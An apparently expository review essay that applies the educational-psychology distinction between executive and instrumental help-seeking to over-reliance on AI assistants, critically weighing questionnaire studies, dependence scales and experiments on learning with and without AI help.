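# Executive and instrumental help-seeking as a way to understand over-reliance on AI assistants

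## The two kinds of help-seeking in educational psychology

Educational psychologists distinguish executive from instrumental help-seeking by what the person asking wants. In executive help-seeking, the person wants someone else to solve the problem, while in instrumental help-seeking they want only enough help to solve it themselves. Psychologists drew the distinction in the early 1980s to describe schoolchildren, who could ask a teacher, a parent or a classmate. Someone stuck on an essay or a program can now ask an AI assistant, a general-purpose system that answers requests in ordinary language and will write the whole thing on request. Over-reliance on such an assistant, meaning reliance that harms users by their own standards, resembles executive help-seeking at first sight. Whether it is the same thing depends on what the two terms mean and how good the evidence behind them is.

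### Asking as a sign of dependence

In the 1950s and 1960s, developmental psychologists counted children's requests for help as a measure of dependence. They expected children to become more self-reliant as they grew, and took frequent requests after early childhood as a sign of faulty upbringing. Sharon Nelson-Le Gall's *Help-Seeking Behavior in Learning* (1985) described how this attitude carried over into later research on adults, most of which dealt with the drawbacks of asking, such as embarrassment or loss of self-esteem. In one experiment she reviewed, Tessler and Schwartz (1972) had college students identify neurotic behaviour in taped conversations, after telling them that success depended on their own mental health and intelligence. The students could consult a set of guidelines, and those with low self-esteem did so sooner and more often than those with high self-esteem. The usual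 explanation is that needing help conflicts with a good opinion of oneself, so people with high self-esteem hold out longer.

Getting help from a teacher is part of being a pupil, but a pupil who asks for it may seem to the teacher and the class to have failed to learn from the lesson.

Nelson-Le Gall replied, first in 1981 and again in the 1985 review, that researchers had considered only the drawbacks of asking for help and ignored those of going without it. A child who keeps working alone on a problem she cannot do may mainly be putting off admitting failure, and if each assignment builds on the one before, she also falls behind. Her persistence may still look like high motivation, because researchers often measured motivation by how long a child worked before giving up. Nelson-Le Gall drew on the developmental psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children first do difficult things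 with someone who plans and checks the work, and gradually take over the planning and checking. Asking for help is one way for a child to start this process. But asking can also replace learning, so a bare count of requests is not much use to a researcher, and Nelson-Le Gall needed a way to sort them.

### Intention, need and amount

She defined executive help-seeking by the student's intention "to have someone else solve a problem or attain a goal." Such a student cares more about the product than the process, and so wants direct help and ready-made solutions. In instrumental help-seeking, the requested help seems "focused on acquiring successful processes of problem solution" and is "limited to the amount and type needed" for the student to reach the solution alone. Hints and explanations are typical examples. She added that one should also judge a request by whether the person needed the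 help, so the same request should be judged differently if the person could easily have managed alone.

An algebra problem shows how these conditions work. A student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5. She multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and gets x = 9. When she puts 9 back into the original equation, the left side is 15 and the right side is 23, so she knows she has made a mistake but not where.

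A student who has mishandled a bracket in an algebra problem might ask the teacher what x is. The teacher says 17, and the student writes it down and goes on to the next problem. If she wanted only the answer, this is executive help-seeking, and she will probably make the same mistake with the next bracket.

She might instead ask for a hint, such as which line to look at again, and still do most of the work herself.

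Or she might ask why the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well as the x. An explanation is more help than a hint, but it is help with the method, and if she understands it she can expand every bracket in the exercise. How much help counts as "needed" depends on the student. Pointing to a line would not help someone who has never seen a bracket, and a full explanation may be the least help that would work.

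Suppose instead that she had expanded the bracket correctly, found x = 17, and checked that both sides come to 39, but still asked the teacher to take her through the first step. A student who was lost could ask in the same words. But she did not need the help, and for Nelson-Le Gall, a student who is good at instrumental help-seeking can also refuse help when she can do the task herself. The request does not quite fit the executive definition either, since she has already solved the problem. Perhaps she wanted reassurance. The two definitions therefore do not cover every request for help, and need has to be judged separately from the kind of help requested.

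Children gradually learn to judge when they need help. In a 1984 study, Nelson-Le Gall had third and fifth graders give a tentative answer to a task, let them ask for help if they wanted it, and then took a final answer. This let her see who had asked for help when already right and who had not asked when wrong. The two grades started with about the same number of correct tentative answers, but the fifth graders asked for help more often when they needed it and ended with fewer wrong answers.

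Nelson-Le Gall accepted that some of the problems learners meet "undoubtedly call for executive help-seeking", though she did not say which ones. She worried that a learner who keeps relying on others for more help than the problem requires may fail to develop independent mastery, and that this "might even induce dependency". In 1985 this was a hypothesis, and she proposed testing it by watching a child work with a helper over a single session. If help creates dependence, the child should ask more and more for the adult's input and gradually hand over control of the solution, whereas if it builds competence, the child's questions should move towards strategy and the child should take more and more steps unprompted. The proposal is a good one, partly because it does not require anyone to know what the child intended by any single request.

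### What later researchers call them

Later researchers renamed both kinds. 彭 (2018), writing in Chinese, lists "adaptive" and "autonomous" as other names for instrumental help-seeking, and "expedient" and "dependent" as other names for executive help-seeking. Psychologists who study employees also use the terms autonomous and dependent help-seeking, according to a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign report on work by its own researchers.

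These names are not quite synonyms. Nelson-Le Gall's definition is about what the student intends. *Antecedents and consequences of academic help-seeking in online STEM learning* (Won and Chang, 2024) describes expedient help-seeking as an attempt to minimise effort, by asking for solutions without explanation or getting others to do the task. That is close to her definition, but a student can want an answer for reasons other than saving effort. "Adaptive" differs more from her term. Gordon (2023), in an account of help-seeking research for Texas State University, defines adaptive help-seeking as a request that makes success more likely now and help less necessary later. Because this definition depends on consequences, nobody can tell whether a request was adaptive until the student meets the next problem. The evaluative names also leave out Nelson-Le Gall's concession that executive help-seeking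 is sometimes the right thing to do. 彭, for example, classes it as non-adaptive behaviour without exception.

The older names can also mislead. "Executive" help-seeking is easier to remember as having someone else execute the task. It is unrelated to executive function, the psychologists' term for the mental skills involved in planning, holding information in mind and resisting impulses. Both terms may appear in the same text. Fulcher's dissertation on help-seeking in young children, for example, lists executive functioning among the separate skills that might go with seeking help well. "Instrumental" can be confusing because, in everyday English, someone who only wants the answer is treating the helper as an instrument.

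### Goals, and not asking at all

Much of the research attributes the choice between asking for the answer and asking for a hint to what the student is trying to achieve. A student with mastery goals (also called learning or task goals) wants to understand something or get better at it. A student with performance goals, or ego goals, wants to look able, or at least to avoid looking unable. Nelson-Le Gall, following the psychologists Carol Dweck and Elaine Elliott, linked these goals to beliefs about ability. People who think of ability as a set of skills they can extend tend to pursue learning and see asking as a form of effort, whereas people who think of it as a fixed quantity that every performance reveals tend to protect their standing and see asking as an admission that they lack ability.

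Butler and Neuman (1995), in *Effects of Task and Ego Achievement Goals on Help-Seeking Behaviors and Attitudes*, tested this by giving difficult puzzles to 159 Israeli children in the second and sixth grades. The children could ask for help, and worked under conditions that emphasized either task goals or ego goals. Those in the task condition were more likely to ask. When they didn't ask, they more often said it was because they wanted to manage by themselves, whereas children in the ego condition more often said they wanted to hide that they couldn't do it. Skill made a difference only in the ego condition, where children of average skill asked more than the strongest or the weakest. Because the experimenters set the conditions, the study gives better evidence of cause than most research on the subject. It shows that goals affect whether children ask for help, but not how asking affects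 their learning.

Surveys of older students show a similar pattern. The psychologist Stuart Karabenick studied 852 students in 13 psychology classes and controlled for the students' own goals. Students who thought their class stressed mastery were more inclined to seek help and less inclined to avoid it, while those who thought it stressed not looking incompetent avoided help more. *Consistently inconsistent* (Wosnitza, Labitzke and colleagues, 2014) summarises a number of such studies: mastery goals are associated with instrumental help-seeking, and performance goals with either avoiding help or executive help-seeking. Avoiding help and asking for the answer are both ways to hide a gap in one's knowledge, because students who are simply given the answer don't have to explain what they don't understand.

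Avoidance, in which students know they need help but do not ask, is therefore a third pattern, and researchers usually measure it separately. In *Determinants of Help Seeking*, 1,029 pupils aged 10 to 12 rated possible reasons for not asking in mathematics class, and the ratings fell into three groups. Some pupils wanted to master the work independently, some wanted to hide poor ability, and some thought that asking would not get the task done any faster. This last reason is usually called "expedient", though other researchers use that word for asking for the answer. Holding off in order to try again is sensible, and 彭 accordingly counts avoidance as adaptive when a pupil wants to work independently, but not when the pupil wants to hide ignorance. In this literature, much of what discourages students from asking is that others will see them do it. A person typing to an AI assistant alone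 has no classmates watching, so the findings about avoidance may apply to assistants less well than the findings about what kind of help people want.

### How questionnaires measure the two kinds

Most of this research relies on questionnaires in which students rate how well statements describe them. UC Santa Cruz's *Help-Seeking*, a modified version of scales that Karabenick published in 2003, has a section on threat with items such as "I would feel like a failure if I needed help." Its section on avoidance includes an item about guessing rather than asking someone. Another section covers whether students would rather go to a faculty member or a fellow student.

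Questionnaire items for executive and instrumental help-seeking vary more than the shared labels suggest. *Shyness and Learning Adjustment in Senior High School Students* uses a Chinese mathematics scale in which a sample executive item is "I copy someone else's answer when I can't solve a mathematical problem". In the instrumental items, the student asks a teacher or a classmate for advice when the meaning of a problem is unclear. *Influence of Adult Attachment on COVID-19 Vaccination Intention*, a study of adults, uses the Help-Seeking Style Scale. The dependency-oriented item is about asking for help with a problem "before I try to solve it on my own", and the autonomy-oriented item is about talking to someone in order to become better at coping.

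Each item covers part of Nelson-Le Gall's definition. Copying is a behaviour that need not involve asking anybody. Asking before trying bears on whether the person needed the help, although a person can ask early and still want only a hint. The item about becoming better at coping is closest to what she meant because it states a purpose. All the items depend on people reporting their own habits accurately, and none records whether the person needed help on a particular occasion. Nelson-Le Gall could check this in 1984 because she had the children's tentative answers.

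It is also unclear whether these habits are stable traits. The Help-Seeking Style Scale treats them as fairly stable preferences, and in one study adolescents' scores were reasonably stable between two points in time. But when Nelson-Le Gall and a colleague observed primary school lessons, girls sought mastery-oriented help more than boys did in mathematics, and boys sought it more than girls did in reading. This difference between subjects suggests that the habits are at least partly a response to the situation.

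*Help-Seeking in an Academic Context* (Martín-Arbós, Castarlenas and Dueñas, 2021) reviewed ten years of research on adolescents and university students and found no agreement on how many components help-seeking has or what they are. The review covered 25 articles, selected from 3,492 search results. It excluded studies that used a questionnaire created only for that study, yet the 25 articles still used 20 different instruments. Three of the articles measured only avoidance of help. Results on how the components relate to one another also conflicted. In one study, students who avoided help also reported more expedient and less adaptive help-seeking, while in another the components were unrelated.

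Later work has not settled the matter. Oh's *Academic Help Seeking of Undergraduate Stem Students* analysed answers from 776 students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics and found four factors instead of the usual three, because adaptive help-seeking split according to whether students turned to teaching staff or to peers. These differences don't undermine the idea that some people want answers and others want to understand, but they make scores harder to compare across studies, since a high "executive" score may mean copying in one study and asking too early in another.

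### Help-seeking and grades

The largest body of evidence on achievement comes from *Academic Help-Seeking and Achievement of Postsecondary Students* (Fong, Gonzales and colleagues, 2023), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 108 studies, with 119 separate samples and 37,941 students in higher education. The studies measured achievement by grades, grade point averages or test scores.

Students who reported seeking help when they needed it did better, but the average correlation was very small. The associations were larger, small to moderate, when Fong and colleagues looked at kinds of help-seeking separately. Executive help-seeking and avoiding help were associated with lower achievement. Instrumental help-seeking was associated with higher achievement, as was formal help-seeking, which means going to an instructor or a college's support staff. This is consistent with Nelson-Le Gall's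 argument that simply counting requests mixes together kinds of help-seeking that should be kept apart.

The correlations between asking for answers and lower grades don't establish that asking for answers lowers grades, because they would look much the same if poor grades led students to ask for answers. Fong told Gordon that students who keep seeking help will see the results compound. That may be so, but Nelson-Le Gall's own review has evidence for the reverse explanation. High-ability children preferred hints and explanations to answers, while low-ability children, especially boys, showed no such preference. She also pointed out that people have to know a fair amount about a subject before they can tell what they are missing. A student who is three chapters behind may ask for the answer because a hint would mean nothing to him, and being behind would also explain his low grade.

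Students' goals could also produce the correlation. A student who is mainly anxious not to look stupid may ask for answers and also study badly, so stopping the requests would do little for the grade. The timing of some studies also makes cause and effect hard to separate. Won and Chang surveyed 213 students in an introductory engineering course towards the end of the term and collected their records after it ended. The students had done most of the coursework when they answered the survey, and could have been describing habits they fell into because the course was going badly.

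Martín-Arbós and colleagues describe a study in which instrumental help-seeking predicted boys' school results even after the researchers allowed for earlier performance and intelligence. This makes it less likely that the association exists only because able pupils ask better questions, though motivation could still explain some of it. In *Reframing the gender gap*, students with a more avoidant and executive pattern of help-seeking earned lower final marks in a course (p = 0.037), but this pattern did not predict their grade point average or whether they stayed on. The measure of help-seeking combined questionnaire answers with visits to office hours and a tutoring centre, so we can't tell how much of the difference in marks had to do with wanting answers and how much with not going for help.

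To find out whether getting answers does harm, a researcher would have to randomly assign people to receive answers or hints, and then test everyone without help.

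## What over-reliance means, and which kind the distinction can detect

Researchers use "over-reliance" for three harms: accepting wrong output, losing a skill or never gaining it, and habitual dependence. People can suffer one without the others, and the way they ask for help mainly bears on their skills. A test without help would show whether people who received answers had learned less than people who received hints, but not how many wrong answers they had accepted while they had help, or whether they now felt uneasy working alone.

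### Accepting wrong output

Research on human-computer interaction defines over-reliance as following a system when it is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) connect this with older work on automation, which contrasted relying too much on a machine with ignoring one that works. They treat over-reliance as an action, usually an unintended one, and give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented. Their definition also includes handing over decisions that people should make themselves, but this is harder to measure, and most researchers count how often people accept wrong advice.

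Experimenters can measure over-reliance by planting mistakes in an AI's suggestions. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) gave 50 undergraduates 14 Python problems, each with a suggestion from an AI chatbot. Six of the suggestions contained deliberate errors, such as a wrong loop condition. They measured a student's over-reliance as the share of those six that the student followed. "Appropriate reliance" meant following the good suggestions and rejecting the bad ones.

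In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, Ren (2026) had students answer each question before they could consult ChatGPT, much as Nelson-Le Gall had collected children's tentative answers in 1984. Of the 342 students, a third worked alone, a third consulted ChatGPT freely, and a third consulted it and answered a short reflection prompt before giving a final answer. Students who consulted it freely accepted 62.4% of its incorrect advice, compared with 39.7% for those who had the reflection prompt.

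A learner may have no answer to give before consulting the AI, though. Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, did not require one when they coded 315 conversations that students had with ChatGPT during quizzes in autumn 2023. They recorded whether ChatGPT was right, whether its reply addressed the question, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. They counted reliance as appropriate when all four were true. To check that this category did not include cheating, they compared the students' prompts with the quiz questions and found that students had typically used their own words. This is some evidence against cheating, but a student can paraphrase a question and still learn nothing from the reply. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that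 measures based on results cannot separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance".

### Losing a skill, or never gaining one

Education researchers are more likely to ask what people can do once they no longer have the assistant. Jin, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *RelianceScope*, contrast research on whether learners can judge the accuracy of AI output with research, including their own, on how learners manage their learning. In the second kind of research, over-reliance begins when learners "lose agency over their learning" and deal with the material in ways that do not teach it to them, even if every answer they receive is correct.

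Researchers usually measure over-reliance by unaided performance, meaning how well people do the same kind of task without the assistant, as in experiments with mathematics students. Losing a skill and never gaining it call for different comparisons. To show that a doctor has lost some of her ability to diagnose, a researcher needs to know how well she diagnosed before she had the assistant. A student who never learned to expand brackets had no skill to lose, so the researcher has to compare her with students who learned without the assistant.

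Some lost skills hardly matter. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of mental arithmetic, since calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. They worry more about writing, judgement and critical reasoning, partly because language models are not yet reliable at these and partly because people need the same abilities to evaluate information of any kind. Better models would weaken only the first reason. If over-reliance is harm by the user's own standards, it also matters whether the user wanted to keep the skill.

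### Habitual dependence

Psychologists who study AI dependence mostly start from research on addiction to the internet, social media and smartphones. They focus on people who turn to an assistant out of habit and feel they cannot manage without it. In *Are students dependent on AI in writing courses?*, Liu, Zhuang and Wang (2026) distinguish dependence from "problematic use", which refers to consequences such as falling grades, and from "addiction", which refers to clinical symptoms such as craving. They still class dependence as a form of problematic use, one in which people surrender their own thinking to AI.

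Researchers measure AI dependence with questionnaires. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale*, review five earlier questionnaires, most of which follow addiction criteria such as preoccupation and withdrawal. They object that someone who uses AI heavily to save time can get the same score as someone who uses it to cope with loneliness. The questionnaire they translated, the LLM-D12, measures these two kinds of use separately. Respondents rate their agreement with twelve statements from 1 to 6, six about tasks and decisions and six about treating the language model as a companion. Among 386 people in Spain, the average rating for "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy" was 2.05, so the typical respondent disagreed.

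A questionnaire of this kind cannot establish whether people could manage alone, and some items have little to do with dependence. In *How academic stress leads to artificial intelligence-generated design dependency*, Wang and Wang (2026) surveyed 492 design students in China about AI design tools. One of their four dependency items is about feeling uneasy without the tools, but another is about following the latest developments, which any keen student might do. Wang and Wang explain the difference between executive and instrumental help-seeking, but their help-seeking items only record whether students need extra support and whether they turn to teachers, peers or the internet. They found that help-seeking partly accounted for the link between stress and dependency, but their data cannot show which kind was involved.

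The word "instrumental" means different things in research on AI dependency and research on help-seeking. The LLM-D12 items about tasks and decisions make up a scale of "instrumental dependency". *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model Dependency Scale* (Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues, 2026) defines this as excessive reliance on language models for completing tasks, solving problems and making decisions. One item is about turning to the model for decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort". Nelson-Le Gall would consider that help the person did not need. A high score for instrumental dependency is therefore closer to executive help-seeking than to instrumental help-seeking.

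Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI dependence and graduate students' research creativity*, also use "instrumental" for task-focused use. They surveyed 1,157 graduate students in China and distinguished "functional" dependence, which they describe as instrumental, from "existential" dependence, in which people feel less capable without AI. Functional dependence had the stronger association with research creativity (a standardised coefficient of 0.457, against 0.147 for existential dependence). The functional scale is about using AI to work efficiently, and the students rated their own creativity, so this result is not evidence that asking for hints, which is "instrumental" in the educational sense, makes researchers more creative.

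### Four cases

The algebra student asks an assistant for x, gets 17, and copies it without thinking. The answer is right, so by Pitts and colleagues' scoring she has relied on the assistant appropriately. If she wanted only the answer, this is also executive help-seeking, though one copied answer is no evidence of a habit. The second description is more useful here because she has probably missed a chance to learn, unless she could already expand brackets.

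Suppose she asks why the 3 has to multiply the 4 as well as the x, and the assistant tells her, wrongly, that it doesn't, because multiplication comes before subtraction. A current assistant is unlikely to get school algebra wrong, but the same could happen with harder material. She studies the explanation carefully, works through the problem and gets x = 9. Her request was a good example of instrumental help-seeking, since she wanted the method and did the work herself, yet she has accepted wrong output and learned a false rule. Putting 9 back into the equation would have exposed the mistake, but checking an answer is part of response use (what a person does with the help received), which Jin and colleagues classify separately from the request.

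Nelson-Le Gall's definitions cover intention, need and amount, but not whether the help is correct. Asking for an explanation might even make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions using a language model, and explanations made them rely more on its answers, both right and wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. The participants were trying to answer correctly rather than learn a method, so students who have to apply an explanation may notice more of its faults. Still, a researcher who looked only at how people asked for help would miss over-reliance that consists of accepting wrong answers.

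A programmer who has an assistant write routine scripts every morning, though she could write them herself, raises a different difficulty. She wants someone else to do the task, which fits the definition of executive help-seeking, but she isn't trying to learn from it. This delegation does her no harm if she checks the scripts and keeps her skills. An AI-dependence questionnaire might or might not classify her as dependent, because she might agree that the assistant is her usual source of help but disagree that she feels uneasy without it. Testing her without the assistant would show whether she is over-reliant now, but someone would have to repeat the test in a year or two in case her skills had faded.

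The treasurer of a small charity might use an assistant only once a year, to prepare the accounts, and be unable to prepare them herself. Any measure based on how often she uses it would miss her dependence. If she never learned bookkeeping and doesn't want to, her position is much like that of someone who pays an accountant. If she did the accounts herself until two years ago and wishes she still could, she has lost a skill she values. Her executive request would be the same in either case.

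The distinction does capture how much of the solving a person intends to do, which plausibly affects what she learns. It may also indirectly affect whether she accepts wrong output. In Pitts and colleagues' experiment, students who rated their knowledge of programming more highly were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones (r = 0.370), so a student who learns more by asking for hints may later catch more errors. This is a guess based on a correlation among 50 students, and any such benefit would have come too late to help the algebra student with her first bracket.

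### Offloading, trust and frequency

Cognitive offloading means using an external aid to reduce mental work. Someone who uses a shopping list is offloading without asking for help. A student who asks which line contains her mistake offloads the search for it, then does the rest herself. Instrumental help-seeking can therefore involve offloading, and a request is executive when the person wants someone else to reach the solution. Ren points out that offloading can be efficient, but becomes a problem for education when students lose track of what they understand and what the tool has supplied. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, define AI dependence as "maladaptive" offloading, so dependence is harmful by definition.

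People might offload tasks to AI because they dislike thinking hard or because they want to save their effort for something else. Coşkun Aslan and colleagues found no correlation between AI dependence and need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking) among 387 people in Turkey. They suggest that dependence may reflect strategic offloading more than avoidance of thought. The lack of a correlation only weakly supports this, because the researchers did not record which tasks people handed over or what they did with the time they saved.

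Trust is an attitude, whereas asking and relying are behaviors. A student with an hour left before a deadline may hand in an assistant's answer even though she half doubts it. Another may trust the assistant completely but ask only for a hint because she has an exam next week. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust affects reliance, but so do saving time and reducing workload. In Pitts and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted more wrong suggestions tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards (r = 0.441), but general trust in AI, measured beforehand, did not correlate significantly with accepting them.

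Frequency of use is the easiest thing to measure, but it is probably the worst substitute for executive help-seeking. *Self-Reported AI Usage for Learning in Computer Science Education* (Luik, Naruskov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 236 students on a university database course in Estonia. Students who scored higher on instrumental help-seeking reported using AI more often (a standardised coefficient of 0.257, controlling for other factors). The coefficient for expedient help-seeking, the paper's term for the executive kind, was also positive but just short of significance (0.171). The gap is small and both scales had rather low reliability, so this does not show that instrumental help-seekers use AI more than executive ones. But it makes it hard to treat heavy use as a sign of executive help-seeking. Students who found asking for help threatening also reported using AI more, as one would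 expect if an assistant lets them ask without classmates watching.

Frequency of use is more closely related to AI dependence. In Tran and colleagues' Spanish sample, people who used a language model several times a day averaged 18 on instrumental dependency (the scale runs from 6 to 36), compared with 13.5 for those who used one less than daily. But scores varied a good deal within each group. Tran and colleagues also deliberately included daily users who felt little dependence and people who felt dependent without using a model daily. They excluded anyone who was neither a regular user nor dependent, which probably made the association look weaker than it is in the general population.

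### Surveys of executive and instrumental AI use

Several surveys from 2026 apply Nelson-Le Gall's distinction directly to AI. The largest, *Investigating the Drivers of Generative AI Help-Seeking*, covered 1,015 students at US colleges and universities. It tested whether students' attitudes to AI, the norms around them and their sense of control over using it predicted their intention to seek each kind of help. The researchers could explain some of these factors (encouragement from professors, for example, was associated with stronger norms in favour of using AI), but none of the factors significantly predicted either executive or instrumental help-seeking. A sample this large would probably have revealed a strong effect, so approval of AI seems to be a poor guide to what people will ask it for. The survey could still have missed a weaker effect, particularly if the factors overlapped.

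*Help-Seeking 2.0* had more success in relating help-seeking to students' motives. It studied STEM undergraduates, using a theory that motivation depends on whether people expect to succeed, what they value in the task and how much it demands of them. Students sought expedient help from AI more when they had low expectations of success, had little interest in the subject for its own sake and felt that the work demanded a lot of them. Those who thought the subject was useful tended to seek instrumental help. The result for expectations is consistent with poor results leading students to ask for answers, since students who expect to do badly may already have good reason to before they ask.

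*How, Not How Much?*, by Tsarmpou, Gavroglou and colleagues, compared the two orientations with frequency of use among 107 undergraduates. Students who used AI instrumentally were more engaged in their studies than those who used it executively, although the two groups did not differ in how often they used it. This supports treating orientation and frequency separately. However, frequent users were also less engaged overall, and with only 107 students the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in frequency between the groups. Students may also ask for explanations because they are already engaged.

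Sorting students into executive and instrumental users may be a mistake in any case. Yin, Gan and Zhao (2026), in *Associations between generative AI usage orientations and critical thinking disposition*, asked 430 students in China how often they used AI in various ways. Their "Tool" scale covered handing over tasks and using the output with little change, and their "Guidance" scale covered asking for explanations, examples and clues. Students who scored higher on one scale tended to score higher on the other (r = 0.266). The two kinds of help-seeking were negatively correlated in Luik and colleagues' survey (−0.32), but those items were about seeking help in general. When items measure how often people use AI in particular ways, heavy users will tend to score high on all of them.

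This overlap affected the results. By itself, the Tool score had almost no correlation with students' reported disposition to think critically (r = −0.044). Once Yin, Gan and Zhao accounted for students' backgrounds, their experience with AI and their other uses of it, the association became clearly negative (−0.189). This means that among students who asked for explanations equally often, those who handed over more work described themselves as somewhat less critical thinkers. Because the students took the survey only once, it cannot show whether handing over work made them less critical or less critical students handed over more.

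All of these surveys depend on students knowing and reporting how they use AI. Pitts and colleagues could check this for accepting wrong output, because they had both students' ratings of their own over-reliance and a record of what the students did. The two correlated at 0.355, so the ratings accounted for about 13% of the variance in behaviour. Nobody has shown that students report more accurately whether they usually want answers or hints, and many may prefer to describe themselves as wanting to learn.

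Chat records give some idea of the gap between the help students say they want and the help they request. In *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), 98 adolescents stated their goals and then worked with an AI tutor. An AI system coded their messages, and on average it classed 75% of each student's requests as instrumental and 25% as executive. These figures are provisional because people were still checking the coding. While 69.7% of the students had said they wanted the AI to check their understanding, on average only 16.3% of their requests asked it to verify anything. At least half of the students who made requests never asked for this.

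## What happens to learning when people ask for answers

Several researchers have let people use an AI assistant and then tested them without it. They have mostly found that people who had asked for answers did worse than people who had asked for hints or explanations. It is harder to show that asking for answers caused the lower scores, because in nearly all these studies people chose what to ask.

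### Taking the assistant away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the right answer at once. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

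The second experiment repeated the first with some corrections, and the third used reading questions like those in the SAT, the American college entrance test. The table shows what share of the final three problems people solved and what share they skipped.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, controls | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
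| 2, fractions | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3, reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The gap measured in the first experiment is probably too large. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the assistant could pass this check by copying. This check and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 controls and only 6 of the 191 people with the assistant, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers first screened everyone on three easy problems done without help. They also gave the controls a sidebar with worked solutions to those problems, so that both groups had some help taken away before the test. The difference in problems solved shrank to six percentage points (p = 0.019), and the difference in skipping was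 no longer significant.

Both differences were significant again in the reading experiment. Still, the evidence that people solve fewer problems after using an assistant that gives answers is more consistent than the evidence that they give up more often.

Two details of the second experiment may also have widened the gap. The instructions urged the controls, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had also come up during practice, so a control who had worked it out by hand a few minutes earlier might simply have remembered the answer.

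### Who asks for answers

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they had mainly asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it.

| Group | People | Solved | Skipped | Change in share solved since the pretest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for answers | 189 | 0.65 | 0.13 | −0.11 |
| Asked for hints | 82 | 0.76 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
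| Did not use the assistant | 37 | 0.89 | 0.07 | +0.11 |
| Controls | 277 | 0.77 | 0.07 | +0.01 |

This is what one would expect if executive help-seeking gets in the way of learning. But only access to the assistant was randomly assigned, and people then chose how to use it. Liu and colleagues infer that the four groups started with similar skill and motivation because their pretest scores did not differ significantly. The pretest was too easy to support that inference. It consisted of three one-step problems such as 3/5 + 1/4, whereas two of the three test problems had several steps. It also lasted only a few minutes, which is too short to distinguish patient people from impatient ones.

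The people who ignored the assistant are the best evidence that the groups differed to begin with. Like the controls, they did every problem themselves, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, while the controls solved 77%. Presumably they were better at fractions or more determined, and the pretest missed it. Self-selection alone can therefore produce a difference of 12 percentage points, which is also the gap between the controls and the people who asked for answers.

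Random assignment allows a rough correction for selection. The control group should include about the same proportion of people who would have ignored an assistant. If those people also averaged 0.89, the rest of the controls averaged about 0.75. The people who used the assistant averaged 0.68, so using it lowered their average by about seven points. If asking for hints had no effect, the whole loss fell on the people who asked for answers, and their average dropped by about ten points. All these averages have margins of error, and the assumption about hints is a guess. But selection seems to account for only a small part of the 12 points, unless asking for hints also did some harm.

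Hint users did no better than the controls on the test. They improved slightly more from the pretest (0.05 compared with 0.01), but the difference is too small to rely on. Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they got a practice problem wrong, so the controls also had some instruction. On this evidence, asking for hints did no harm, but it taught people no more than practising without them.

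### Solutions and explanations in a programming lesson

Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting had studied the same question earlier with people learning to program, in *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024). They began with 113 students in two graduate courses at a Dutch university in spring 2023. They could not see who used ChatGPT for homework, so they had ChatGPT answer each question 50 times and measured how similar each student's code was to the closest answer. Students whose earlier code looked more like ChatGPT's got lower grades on later questions.

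To get closer to cause and effect, the study used ChatGPT outages, which kept some students from using it at times they had not chosen. By this estimate, each earlier answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered later grades by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an answer that had nothing in common with ChatGPT's.

The direction of this result is more believable than its size, because ten such answers would lower every later grade by 0.6 in a class where the average grade was 0.95. The later questions were also homework, which students could again do with ChatGPT, so the grades do not measure unaided performance. The researchers had only the code that students handed in, so they could not tell who had asked for explanations.

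They could do this in two laboratory experiments in June 2024. German university students, about four in five of whom had never used the programming language Python, took a 20-question test. They then had 45 minutes to work through up to 24 short lessons, each ending in an exercise, and took a second, similar test. Some, chosen at random, could use GPT-3.5 during the lessons but not during the tests. Unlike people in the fraction experiments, everyone earned one euro for each question they solved on the second test, which gave them a reason to learn. Access to GPT-3.5 made no significant difference to how much people learned in either experiment (107 people in the first, 69 in the second).

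The two experiments differed only in whether people could copy and paste. Software on the laboratory's computers happened to block this during the first experiment, so anyone who wanted the assistant to do an exercise had to retype it. The researchers enabled copy and paste for the second. They also classified every message by what the person wanted. Pasting in an exercise or writing "solve this task" counted as a request for a solution, and asking what the str() function does counted as a request for an explanation. These categories come fairly close to executive and instrumental help-seeking. In the second experiment, people sent 42% of their requests for solutions before attempting the exercise, when they could hardly have known whether they needed help.

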